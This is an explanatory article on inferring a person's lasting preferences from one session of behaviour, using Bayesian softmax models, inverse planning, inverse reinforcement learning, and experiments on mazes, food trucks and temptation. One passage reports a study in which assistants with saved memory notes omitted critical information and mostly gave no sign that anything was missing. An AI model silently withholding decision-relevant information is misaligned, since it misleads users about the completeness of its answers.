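# Inferring a User's Persistent Preferences from a Single Interaction Session

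## What is being inferred, and from what evidence

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do or say. Economists do it with purchases, psychologists with choices in experiments, and designers of recommender systems and chat assistants with clicks and conversations. One common version of the problem is to infer a person's persistent preferences from a single session. A session is one continuous episode of interaction or observed behaviour by one person, and a persistent preference is a ranking of outcomes that the person keeps across sessions and situations. A session gives more direct evidence of the person's immediate goal, which may or may not reflect a persistent preference.

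Suppose someone using an assistant for the first time asks for a cheap hotel in Lisbon on Friday and books the 60-euro room it finds. This person may be thrifty. They may also be short of money this week, or have a dawn flight and not want to pay more for a room they will use for only five hours. They would have typed the same request in each case.

Inferring a lasting preference from the booking takes two steps. The assistant first infers from the choice of the 60-euro room that the traveller wanted to spend little, rather than, say, to stay on that street. It then infers from what the traveller wanted in this session that they persistently prefer cheap rooms to comfortable ones. Either inference can be wrong while the other is right. For example, the assistant can be right that the traveller wanted to save money on Friday but wrong to expect the same on any later trip.

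Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009) made the same distinction in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, in a diagram of how people explain one another's behaviour. General preferences apply across situations and guide the new goals people form in each one, and those goals lead to actions. The paper built and tested a model of the step from goals to actions, but only sketched the step from preferences to goals.

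Designers of assistants still have to take a position on the upper part. *VISAGENT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice system for China's 114 hotline, a telephone line for everyday services. In its worked example, a caller wants a hotel in Suzhou for one night at under 600 yuan, with a king-size bed and preferably breakfast, and takes the first one offered. The system stores these details as context about a recent task. It records a budget or a bed type as a preference only when the same choice recurs over several bookings, and it keeps a separate list, empty in the example, for preferences that callers say hold generally. The rule is cautious, but the team has not evaluated the memory component, so nobody knows yet how well the rule works.

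*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a test in which a language model must fill in details that a user left out of a request. For example, a search for one- or two-star hotels is labelled as expressing a "low_cost" preference. Yoon, Kim and Kim grant that a single such choice may be incidental, and when the history contains only one, the model has to find support for the preference in the user's other choices. However, they impose the preference's persistence across sessions when they build the data, rather than discovering it.

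In one prompt, *EpiPersona* (2026) gives a language model a conversation, the reply the user chose and the reply the user rejected, and instructs it to infer the stable preference behind the choice. "Stable" here means that the preference transfers across contexts and is unlikely to change with short-term or situational factors. The definition is sensible, and the prompt allows an empty answer. But a single choice provides evidence from only one context, so any conclusion about transfer has to come from prior assumptions about people.

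Sometimes the user's own words show whether a preference is lasting or temporary. In a session that Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded with their voice assistant in *Jarvis*, a user whose snack budget is usually forty dollars asks for sixty, for tonight only. The assistant attaches the sixty to tonight's snack plan and leaves the forty in memory. Wang, Cai and colleagues use the term "memory drift" for the opposite outcome, in which tonight's figure overwrites the usual one. The words "usually" and "only tonight" distinguish the two budgets, but the request for a cheap hotel came with no such words. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists among its open questions the general problem of how a system might distinguish a user trying out a new hobby from an expert with a settled way of working. Work on single sessions has mostly been able to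 avoid this problem. As *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out, such work often assumes one definite goal and a static user profile, and neither assumption holds when the same person keeps coming back for months.

### Choice as definition and choice as evidence

The most direct way to infer what people want from what they do is to assume that they prefer what they choose. This assumption is called revealed preference. In its simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry on preferences, X is at least as good as Y for a person if the person chose X from a set of options that included Y. If the traveller to Lisbon chose the 60-euro room when a 140-euro room was on the same screen, then by this definition the 60-euro room is at least as good for the traveller.

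The entry also gives a counterexample in which a dinner guest, Erna, is offered the last apple in the basket and declines it out of politeness. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Someone who watched only the actual dinner would wrongly conclude that Erna prefers no dessert to an apple.

Economists who read the theory in behaviourist terms would reply that a preference for apples is just a pattern in choices, with no hidden fact behind it. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so a choice is at best evidence of a preference. The mentalist reading suits the single-session problem better because it allows the observer to be wrong about what the person wants. Behaviourists still face much the same difficulty, since one session contains very little of the pattern they call a preference.

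### Two cafes

Anyone who treats a choice as evidence needs a way to state how strong the evidence is. The usual tools come from probability. A reward function, or utility function, assigns numbers to outcomes or actions to represent how much a person wants them. An observer starts with a prior, which is a belief about those numbers before the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. The posterior, the belief after the evidence, follows by Bayes' rule:

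$$P(\text{preference} \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{preference}) \times P(\text{preference})$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". For each hypothesis, the observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

The likelihood requires a theory of how wants turn into acts. If people always took the best option, a single choice would settle every question, and a person who later chose differently would be an impossibility. Softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann choice, is more forgiving. It is a model in which people choose better options more often, in proportion to the exponential of their value. For two cafes A and B with utilities $u_A$ and $u_B$,

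$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{e^{\beta u_A}}{e^{\beta u_A} + e^{\beta u_B}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person acts on the preference. At $\beta = 0$ the person is equally likely to choose either option, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost never chooses the worse one.

Imagine a new colleague who likes one of the two cafes better by one unit of utility, with $\beta = 1$. The observer has no idea which cafe it is and gives each a prior of 0.5. If she prefers A, she goes there with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73. If she prefers B, she goes to A with probability 0.27. One day she goes to A. The posterior that she prefers A is then

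$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.73$$

Three visits to A on unrelated days are much stronger evidence. The likelihoods multiply to $0.73^3 \approx 0.39$ if she prefers A and $0.27^3 \approx 0.02$ if she prefers B, so the posterior probability that she prefers A rises to 0.95.

A single visit would also have produced 0.95 if $\beta$ were 3 instead of 1. The weight of a choice therefore depends on an assumption about the chooser that the choice itself does not supply. The observer also cannot separate $\beta$ from the size of the preference, because the formula depends only on their product. A mild preference that she follows strictly can lead to the same behaviour as a strong one that she follows loosely.

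Multiplying the three likelihoods was legitimate only because the visits were independent given her preference. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) combines a prior over reward functions with softmax behaviour in the same way. It also computes the probability of a sequence of actions as a product, with one factor for each action given the situation at that step. The product is correct if the description of the situation includes everything that influenced the action, but it may be wrong if the description leaves out, for example, the weather.

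Suppose all three visits fell on one rainy day, and that A is next door to the office while B is across the square. There is an even chance that she goes to A every time to stay dry, whatever she thinks of the coffee, and an even chance that the rain doesn't affect her choice. The three visits now have probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.39 \approx 0.70$ if she prefers A, and $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.51$ if she prefers B. The posterior probability that she prefers A is 0.58. It would also be 0.58 after one visit in the same rain, so the observer learned nothing about her taste from the second and third visits together. Ten visits to A would lower it to 0.51, because such a long unbroken run suggests that she was avoiding the rain.

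In many sessions, a user's actions share the same circumstances. A user who clicks on eleven budget hotels in ten minutes has the same bank balance and the same trip in mind for every click. The eleven clicks make the user's current goal nearly certain, but they reveal little more about the user's persistent preferences than two clicks would. How much one session should count towards a judgement of the person depends on how much people vary from day to day, which researchers can measure.

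### Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse planning means inferring goals or preferences by working out which ones would have led a planning agent to act as observed. Baker and colleagues stated the idea in full in 2009 and compared it with people's judgements of figures moving through mazes. An earlier conference paper by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, had already used the name.

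Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning form of the same task. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), the paper usually cited for it, defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero for everything always belongs to that set, since no behaviour is then better than any other. To choose among the candidates, they used rules that favour reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. These rules yield an answer, but the preference for wide margins is the researcher's assumption and is not inferred from the behaviour.

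The assumed link between what a person wants and what they do is another source of error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this link a behavioural model. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, which fully describes what an agent does in each situation. Softmax choice and perfect optimality are two such models. Both are far too simple for human beings, and the paper's mathematical analysis indicates that even very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. The observer who forgot the rain had a faulty behavioural model.

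### Limits, rules of thumb and habits

Softmax choice models mistakes as random slips that become rarer as the options differ more in value. But people also depart from their preferences in systematic ways.

Bounded rationality is decision-making that departs systematically from the optimum because of limits on computation, knowledge or self-control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that Herbert Simon introduced the term to replace the perfectly informed optimiser of economic theory with a chooser who has only the information and computing capacity of a real organism. For example, a traveller who faces 300 hotels, each with its own city tax and breakfast charge, cannot work out the full price of them all, and books a more expensive room than an equally good one further down the list. An observer who assumes she chose optimally will look for a preference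 that explains why she picked the more expensive room.

A traveller who books the first room under 100 euros with a decent rating is using a heuristic, a rule of thumb that picks an action without comparing all options. The booking is good evidence about his price limit but poor evidence about his taste in hotels, because he would have booked a different hotel if the page had been sorted differently.

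A habit is an action triggered by a familiar cue because it was repeated and rewarded in the past, whether or not the person still wants the result. For example, a consultant who spent two years on a tight travel allowance might still sort by lowest price whenever a booking page opens, although the allowance is gone and she could afford better. Her habit does not average out over more sessions, as random slips tend to, so an observer who treats each search as a fresh choice becomes more confident in a false conclusion with each session. Psychologists can tell habits from goal-directed choices, but most of their methods require changing the situation and watching what the person does next.

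### From one guess to every later session

A wrong guess about a user's preferences does little harm if the assistant uses it only once. A traveller who is shown a list of hostels can ask for something nicer. The guess does more harm when the assistant saves it and applies it in every later session.

Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five language models a chat about an ordinary task, such as organising a garage, in which the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models then wrote their own notes for future use. Depending on the model, 78 to 100 percent of the notes recorded the remark, and one note turned it into a general instruction to use gentle language and keep tasks from feeling overwhelming. In later answers on unrelated subjects, four of the five models left out information critical to the user's decision 5 to 14 percentage points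 more often than they did with no such note. Some of that increase came from having an earlier chat in memory, since only one model showed a clear rise over its results with the same chat minus the remark.

The evidence is firmer for preferences that the user states outright. Saving one line about the user's preference for short, simple answers made all five models omit critical information more often. In the worst case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of answers with such omissions rose from 16 to 64 percent. Between 78 and 96 percent of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. A user who cannot see the omission has no reason to correct the saved line, so the assistant keeps applying it.

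## One walk past the food trucks: inferring a goal by inverse planning

A saved guess does less harm if it was right when it was saved, and a few seconds of behaviour can sometimes support a good guess. The strongest evidence comes from experiments on how people interpret one another's movements. In one, observers watch a student walk past a food truck, look round a corner and come back, and they conclude that he most wanted a truck that never appears. Inverse planning explains how they could infer this. The psychologists who developed the method started with a simpler scene, a dot moving through a maze.

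### Aliens in a maze

In the first of their three experiments from 2009, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people 99 short animations of a dot crossing a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. They told the viewers the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused before the alien arrived, and viewers rated how likely each goal was.

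Viewers drew different conclusions from the same path depending on whether the wall had a gap. When the wall was solid, an alien walking round its end could have been going to A or B, and viewers rated the two goals similarly. When a gap offered a short cut to B and the alien still walked round the wall, viewers thought B much less likely, since an alien going to B would have used the gap.

Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with several models. The best one assumed that aliens plan efficiently but occasionally change goals, and its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.97. A model in which the alien could never change its goal reached 0.82. A crude rule that the goal is probably whatever the alien last moved towards did almost as well, at 0.96, because most paths pointed fairly clearly at one goal. The rule failed when the latest step fitted A and B equally well. In those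 cases, viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the alien had earlier ignored the gap, whereas the rule gave them about equal probability.

### The calculation, step by step

Inverse planning turns a path into a probability for each goal in four steps.

1. List the goals the alien might have, and give each a prior probability.
2. For each goal, work out the cheapest way to reach it from every square. In the maze a straight step costs 1, a diagonal step costs $\sqrt{2}$, and standing still costs 1 as well, so an efficient alien keeps moving.
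3. For each goal, compute how probable the observed path would be if the alien had that goal.
4. Combine these likelihoods with the priors by Bayes' rule.

Softmax choice supplies the probabilities in the third step. If $C_g(s,a)$ is the expected total cost of reaching goal $g$ when the alien stands on square $s$ and takes action $a$, then

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta C_g(s,a')}}$$

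The probability of the whole path is the product of these terms, one for each step.

Suppose the route to B has length 10 through the gap and 14 round the wall. We simplify the arithmetic by treating this as one choice between two routes, with $\beta = 1$. An alien bound for B goes round the wall with probability $e^{-14}/(e^{-10}+e^{-14})$, or about 0.02. If going round is the shorter way to A by the same margin, an alien bound for A goes round with probability 0.98. Seeing the alien go round the wall therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by about 55.

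### The truck that never appears

The aliens could see the whole maze, so viewers didn't have to work out what an alien believed. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) used animations in which they did. In these, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three trucks serve the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots, and a spot may be empty. From the door the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

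People who watched this judged that he wanted Mexican food most, Korean next and Lebanese least. They also judged that he had set out believing the Mexican truck was probably behind the building.

A small version of the calculation leads to the same favourite. In it, each truck has a prior of one third, and the two halves of the walk have the following probabilities, chosen for illustration.

| Student's favourite | Walks past the Korean truck | Then turns back from the Lebanese truck | Whole path |
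|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.055 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Lebanese | 0.9 | 0.055 | 0.05 |
| Mexican | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

A student who likes Korean food best would probably have stopped at the first truck, and one who likes Lebanese food best would have stayed at the second. A student who hoped for Mexican food has to settle for his second choice, which could equally well be either truck, hence the 0.5. The equal priors cancel, so

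$$P(\text{Mexican} \mid \text{path}) = \frac{0.45}{0.05 + 0.05 + 0.45} \approx 0.82$$

Korean and Lebanese end up with a probability of 0.09 each. Before the student turned back, Lebanese and Mexican each had a probability of 0.49, so an observer who left then could not have told which one the student preferred. The result also depends on the prior. If only one student in ten on campus liked Mexican food best and the rest were split evenly between Korean and Lebanese, the same walk would give Mexican a probability of 0.5.

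The published model uses finer hypotheses, each combining a utility for every truck with a set of probabilities for what the student expects to find in the far spot. The model updates those expectations when the spot comes into the student's line of sight, and each step slightly lowers the student's total utility. It has to infer beliefs and desires together because either can explain a walk. A student who goes straight to the Korean truck may love Korean food, or may assume there is nothing behind the building.

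Baker and colleagues made 78 scenarios by varying the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the path. They left out five that made no sense as the behaviour of a rational student, and analysed 16 people's ratings of the other 73. On seven-point scales, participants rated how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed each possibility about the far spot. The table shows how well the full model and three simpler ones correlated with the average ratings.

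| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student already knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only, without any planning | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The full model is the only one that does well in both columns. But the 73 scenarios fall into only seven types, according to which trucks are present and where the student goes. Within a type, the model's predictions had almost no relation to differences in the desire ratings, with a partial correlation of 0.07. The figure of 0.91 therefore mostly reflects differences between the seven types, as rated by 16 observers.

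A second experiment used the same calculation to infer the scene from known preferences, rather than preferences from a known scene. Baker and colleagues told 176 people online which of three food carts a person preferred, showed them the person's path while searching but not the carts, and asked where each cart stood. The model's inferences had a correlation of 0.91 with the participants' answers.

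All these correlations measure agreement between a model and observers, not accuracy, because the student is a triangle on a screen and has no favourite food. Baker and colleagues suggest that observers may well be accurate about movement towards food, since people probably plan such movements efficiently, but that observers may also assume rational planning in settings where people do not plan well.

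### Why costly actions are informative

Removing the cost of walking made the model much worse, and not only for trucks. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, express the utility of an action as the reward of the goal minus the cost of reaching it:

$$U = R - C$$

If a person climbs a hill that takes 4 units of effort to reach something, its reward to them is probably above 4. If they turn back from a hill that would take 7, the reward is probably below 7. If they had taken something within arm's reach, an observer would have learned only that its reward was probably above zero. The student's walk is informative for the same reason, because he passed a good lunch and took extra steps to look for another.

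Liu and colleagues tested whether infants reason this way. They showed ten-month-olds an animated character that jumped a low barrier to reach one companion but refused a medium one. For another companion, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. The character accepted and refused each companion equally often, so infants could tell which one it valued more only from the effort it was willing to make. Then it stood on level ground between the two. Infants looked longer, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise, when it went to the companion for which it had made the smaller effort. The result held in two further experiments that replaced the barriers with ramps and gaps. Across all 80 infants, looking time averaged 27 seconds for the unexpected choice and 22 seconds for the expected one.

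Danger can also serve as a cost. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) kept the jumps physically identical and varied only the depth of the trench. Thirteen-month-olds expected the character to prefer the goal for which it had risked the longer fall, but ten-month-olds did not do so consistently. Infants' use of costs and benefits seems to have other limits. *Infants do not use payoff information to infer individual goals* (Tatone, 2023) reports a negative result for scenes in which agents act jointly.

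The infants in the barrier experiment inferred a preference as well as an immediate goal, and expected that preference to hold in a scene with no barriers. This is a small step towards the general preferences that a designer of assistants wants to know about. However, the infants saw both scenes during one short visit to the laboratory, so we don't know whether they would expect the same preference a week later.

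### A single choice from a menu

Choosing from a menu means giving up the other options, even when nobody has to walk anywhere. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) studies what observers infer from one such choice. In its opening example, Alice orders a boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich. If hers was the only box with aubergine, she may be very fond of it, but if it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie.

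Jern and colleagues' model adds up the utilities of everything in an option, applies softmax choice, and inverts the result with Bayes' rule. They asked participants to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for an item called X. The top-ranked choice was one in which a person takes X alone and turns down an option with four other items. Participants saw much weaker evidence when a person took X together with three other items and turned down a single item.

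For example, suppose each sweet is worth 1 unit, except X, which may be worth 1 or 3. A person picks X alone over a bag of four other sweets with probability 0.27 if X is worth 3, and 0.05 if it is worth 1. Seeing that choice multiplies the odds that X is worth 3 by more than five. A person picks a bag with X and three other sweets over a single other sweet with probability 0.99 if X is worth 3, and 0.95 if it is worth 1. Almost everyone would take that bag in either case, so an observer learns almost nothing about X from that choice.

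The model's predictions matched the participants' rankings. In a further experiment, people did not expect others to choose perfectly, which supports using softmax choice. A record of what the user picked is therefore of little use to an assistant without a record of what else was on the screen. A click on the only hotel with a pool is better evidence that the user wants a pool than a click on one of ten hotels with pools.

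### Where the candidate goals come from

The researchers chose the possible goals in the mazes and on the campus, and Bayes' rule can only divide probability among those goals. If the student had walked around the building to look for a friend, the calculation above would still have given the Mexican truck a probability of 0.82.

Outside the laboratory, people have to come up with the possible goals themselves. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied this with a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and observers guess the word. Depending on the round, the blocks could spell between 145 and 807 English words. Their model first makes a quick guess from the statistics of English spelling, such as "pink" when the tower reads "ink". It then checks the guess by inverse planning. If the player puts a T on top of the unused P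 block, "pink" becomes improbable, because a player who wanted that word would have to take the T off again. After each move, the model drops guesses that explain the moves badly and proposes new ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had 100 people each play 8 of 16 scenarios. They measured how much a model's guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many guesses it kept at a time. Guessing without the check scored 0.30 to 0.32, and an exact calculation over every possible word scored 0.31. These margins are small, but the evidence is clearer in the rounds where the obvious completion made no sense given the player's moves. In those rounds, people and the combined model were both considerably more accurate than guessing without the check.

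The combined model was most like people when it kept only two guesses at a time. Keeping so few saves effort, but an early mistake can persist. In one round, the first moves suggested "atom" and "custom", and both people and the model kept those words as guesses after further moves. An assistant that proposes its own explanations of a user's behaviour could be misled in the same way by the first few clicks of a session.

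Observers also consider only some of the ways to reach each goal. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) had 47 adults watch an agent collect coloured parts and judge what it meant to build. There were many possible routes to each product. Full inverse planning correlated with the adults' judgements at 0.77, and a model that favours easily predicted plans reached 0.92. Nakahashi and Yamada designed the tasks so that the two models would disagree, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary scenes. The lower correlation also does not show that full inverse planning is wrong about the agent, because if the agent does compare all the routes, the observers have misread it.

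Inverse planning requires a formal description of the scene as well as a list of goals, and researchers used to write that description by hand. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model, GPT-3.5, instead. Its scenarios describe a game show in which Alice tries to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy, often behind locked doors. GPT-3.5 translates each sentence into code for the layout, the rules or Alice's actions. An ordinary planning program then generates maps that fit the description and applies inverse planning to them.

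The translation matters because one rule can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the bronze trophy is behind a red door, the gold and silver trophies are behind a green door, and Alice picks up a red key. If keys open doors of their own colour, she is after the bronze. In one version of the game, keys open only doors of a different colour, so picking up the red key suggests she is after the gold or silver.

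Ying and colleagues compared their system with 46 people on 18 scenarios. It predicted people's judgements better than language models that were asked for the answer directly. GPT-4, the largest model they tried, did moderately well alone, mainly on the simpler scenarios. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the system's advantage may have shrunk. The description still named all three trophies, so the system only had to formalise goals it was given.

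### From today's lunch to a lasting taste

The model assumes only that the student's desires stay constant during a single episode. Participants in the food-truck experiment rated how much he "liked" each truck, and that word suggests a lasting taste. But Baker and colleagues changed the student's colour and name between scenarios so that participants would not apply what they had learned about one student to the next. No participant had to predict where the same student would eat on another day.

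*Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning* uses the example of a friend who saw a comedy today to raise the missing question of whether he likes comedies in general. Our conclusion will probably depend on what else was playing and on the films he chose before. Inverse planning makes good use of the alternatives, but his earlier choices lie outside the session.

An observer can extend the calculation from the goal of the moment to a persistent preference by adding an assumption about how often people want their lasting favourite. Suppose that on 60 percent of days the student wants the food he generally likes best, and that he wants each of the others on 20 percent. The walk gave a probability of 0.82 that he wanted Mexican food today. The probability that it is his lasting favourite is then

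$$0.82 \times 0.6 + 0.18 \times 0.2 \approx 0.53$$

A clearer walk would not help much. Even if he had announced at the door that he was looking for the Mexican truck, the probability that it is his lasting favourite would rise only to 0.6. If people wanted their lasting favourite on 90 percent of days, the original walk would give 0.75. An observer can learn the right percentage only by following people over several days, not from this one walk.

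Some sessions contain better evidence of a stable aim than one walk does. In the last of the maze experiments, Baker and colleagues showed 23 people up to four paths by the same alien, each from a different starting point to the same destination. When every path made a detour through the same square, viewers came to expect the alien to pass through it from a new starting point as well, but not when a wall explained the detour. A model that allowed for intermediate stops correlated with their predictions at 0.96. In the model, the alien's aim stayed the same from path to path, so the experiment shows how people generalise but does not test whether they are right to do so.

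The hotel assistant could look for the same pattern. If a user plans three trips in one sitting, to different cities and for different reasons, and pays extra for a quiet street each time, that is better evidence of a lasting preference than eleven clicks on quiet hotels for one trip. Something about that day, such as a bad night's sleep, could still have influenced all three bookings.

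## A walk that ends at the doughnut shop: temptation, false beliefs and limited planning

The model of the hungry student allowed for a false belief about which truck was behind the building, but it assumed that he walked sensibly given his beliefs, which people often fail to do. Suppose Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Her walk is inefficient whichever place she prefers, because she could have kept going to the cafe or gone to another branch of the doughnut shop that was closer to where she started. An observer who assumes softmax choice can explain the walk only as a random mistake.

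Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use Alice's walk to argue that an observer should explicitly model errors such as giving in to temptation or believing something false. They infer a person's errors and preferences together.

### Why Alice goes in

Their explanation uses hyperbolic discounting, a model of impatience in which a reward worth $U$ on arrival is worth less the longer the person has to wait for it:

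$$\text{value now} = \frac{U}{1 + kd}$$

Here $d$ is the delay and $k$ measures how impatient the person is. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55 today, so the person takes 100 dollars now instead. But 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 3.23 today and 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 3.44, so when both sums are a month away, she would rather wait for the larger one. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the 100 dollars.

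Alice changes her mind in the same way. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to her and lunch at the cafe is worth 11, with $k = 1$ and delays in minutes. The nearer doughnut shop is five minutes from her starting point. The walk to the cafe takes eight minutes and passes the shop's other branch after six.

| Option | Value at the start | Value one minute from the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 6/6 = 1.00 | behind her |
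| Branch on the way | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/2 = 3.00 |
| Cafe | 11/9 = 1.22 | 11/4 = 2.75 |

At the start the cafe is her best option, so she heads for it. A minute from the branch, the doughnut is almost within reach while lunch is still three minutes away, so she chooses the doughnut. She would not have changed her mind under exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same percentage of its value with every minute of delay. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that this is the only form of discounting that never reverses a ranking just because time passes.

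Economists would call Alice a naive agent because she plans as if she will rank the options at the door the way she ranks them now. Beth has the same tastes and impatience, but she is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her own change of mind. She knows the direct road would end at the branch, which is worth only 0.86 to her at the start. A nine-minute detour to the cafe avoids the branch and is worth 1.10, so she takes it. Without a detour, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop, unless the cafe were so good that she could trust herself to walk past the branch.

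In the formal model, both agents apply softmax choice to expected utility. For an agent in place $s$ considering action $a$,

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the place and action that follow. The delay $d$ is zero for whatever the agent is doing now. The two agents differ only in how they predict $a'$. Alice predicts her next choice with the delay set to $d+1$, as though she will still be looking at the doughnut from a distance. Beth sets it to zero, which is how she really will choose when she gets there.

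### Working back to the preference

An observer who sees only the walk doesn't know how impatient the walker is or whether she is naive, so Evans and colleagues infer these traits together with her preferences and beliefs. Each hypothesis specifies the utility of every restaurant, her beliefs about which ones are open, whether she discounts and whether she does so naively, the size of $k$, and the amount of softmax noise. Each component has a uniform prior over a limited range, and a program applies Bayes' rule to a grid of combinations. The result is a joint posterior, which gives the probability of each combination and shows which conclusions depend on one another.

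The posterior for Alice's walk favours either a lot of noise or naive discounting. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have walked past the branch. At the door of the branch, a doughnut is worth its full 6 and lunch, two minutes away, is worth a third of its value, so lunch must be worth less than 18 for her to stop. Given the distances above, it must be worth more than 9 for her to have set out. A successful walk could not have put an upper limit on how much she likes the cafe.

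False beliefs add further explanations. Suppose Beth's detour also leads towards a noodle shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. In the joint posterior, a strong liking for noodles is correlated with a belief that the shop was open. If she knew it was closed, her walk is not evidence of how much she likes noodles.

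### What people conclude from the same walks

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to see whether people reason this way. In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's and rated four explanations on a three-point scale. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. They found it less plausible that the walker wanted some variety, enjoyed a long walk or simply liked doughnuts.

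However, these participants knew that the walker was fully informed about the restaurants. They had also watched two earlier episodes that suggested she preferred the cafe. In the second experiment, 31 people saw Alice's walk and 40 saw Beth's without any of this information, and they wrote down their own explanations. Several explanations were now possible. Alice might not have known that the nearer shop was open, or she might have liked the other branch better. Beth might have been on her way to the noodle shop.

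Both the participants and the model gave more weight to false beliefs and ordinary preferences than to temptation. The model does so because temptation explains Alice's walk only if her utilities fall within a narrow range, while not knowing about the nearer shop explains it for almost any fondness for doughnuts. An assistant meeting a user for the first time is in the same position as the participants, and would need to know something about what the user normally does before temptation became the best explanation of a single lapse.

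The third experiment supplied some of that knowledge. Fifty people watched the same walker on three occasions. She chose doughnuts twice and the cafe once, taking Beth's detour on her way to the cafe. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, and 54 percent of the participants agreed, even though she chose doughnuts more often. The detour is stronger evidence than the other walks because it was a longer route and is hard to explain unless she wanted to keep away from the doughnuts. A model without discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise, which makes its predictions of her next choice vague.

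Neither figure is decisive. The 54 percent is 27 people, and an even split falls within the paper's margin of 7 points. The 0.59 depends on the prior, and it is higher if the observer starts by assuming that heavy noise is unlikely. The experiment gives stronger evidence that many people do more than count choices, and weaker evidence that they can reliably account for temptation. As with the food trucks, there are no real preferences to check the answers against. Evans and colleagues call finding a better standard a priority for later work.

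### A paper finished on the ninth day

An observer who ignores discounting can also badly misjudge how much someone cares about a task. Suppose a student has nine days to write a paper and doesn't write it until the ninth. Writing it causes her 10 units of tedium whichever day she does it, and the finished paper is worth 30 units to her on the tenth day, minus a small amount for each day she delays. If she did not discount, she would have no reason to wait, and should write the paper on the first day or not at all.

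With $k = 1$ and delays in days, tedium today weighs 10 and the same tedium tomorrow weighs 5, so she always prefers to start later. On the ninth day she can no longer delay, so she compares 10 units of tedium with a reward of 30/2, or 15, and writes the paper.

Now take an observer who knows about softmax noise but not about discounting, and who thinks it equally likely that the paper is worth 30 to her and that it is worth only 5. If she cares, one day is nearly as good as another, so the observer expects her to wait with a probability of about one half each day. If she hardly cares, the observer expects her to wait with a probability of about 0.99. After six days of waiting, the posterior that she hardly cares is

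$$\frac{0.99^6}{0.99^6 + 0.5^6} \approx 0.98$$

It passes 0.99 after seven days. When she finally writes the paper, it falls only to 0.70, because eight delays in a row still seem so unlikely for someone who cares.

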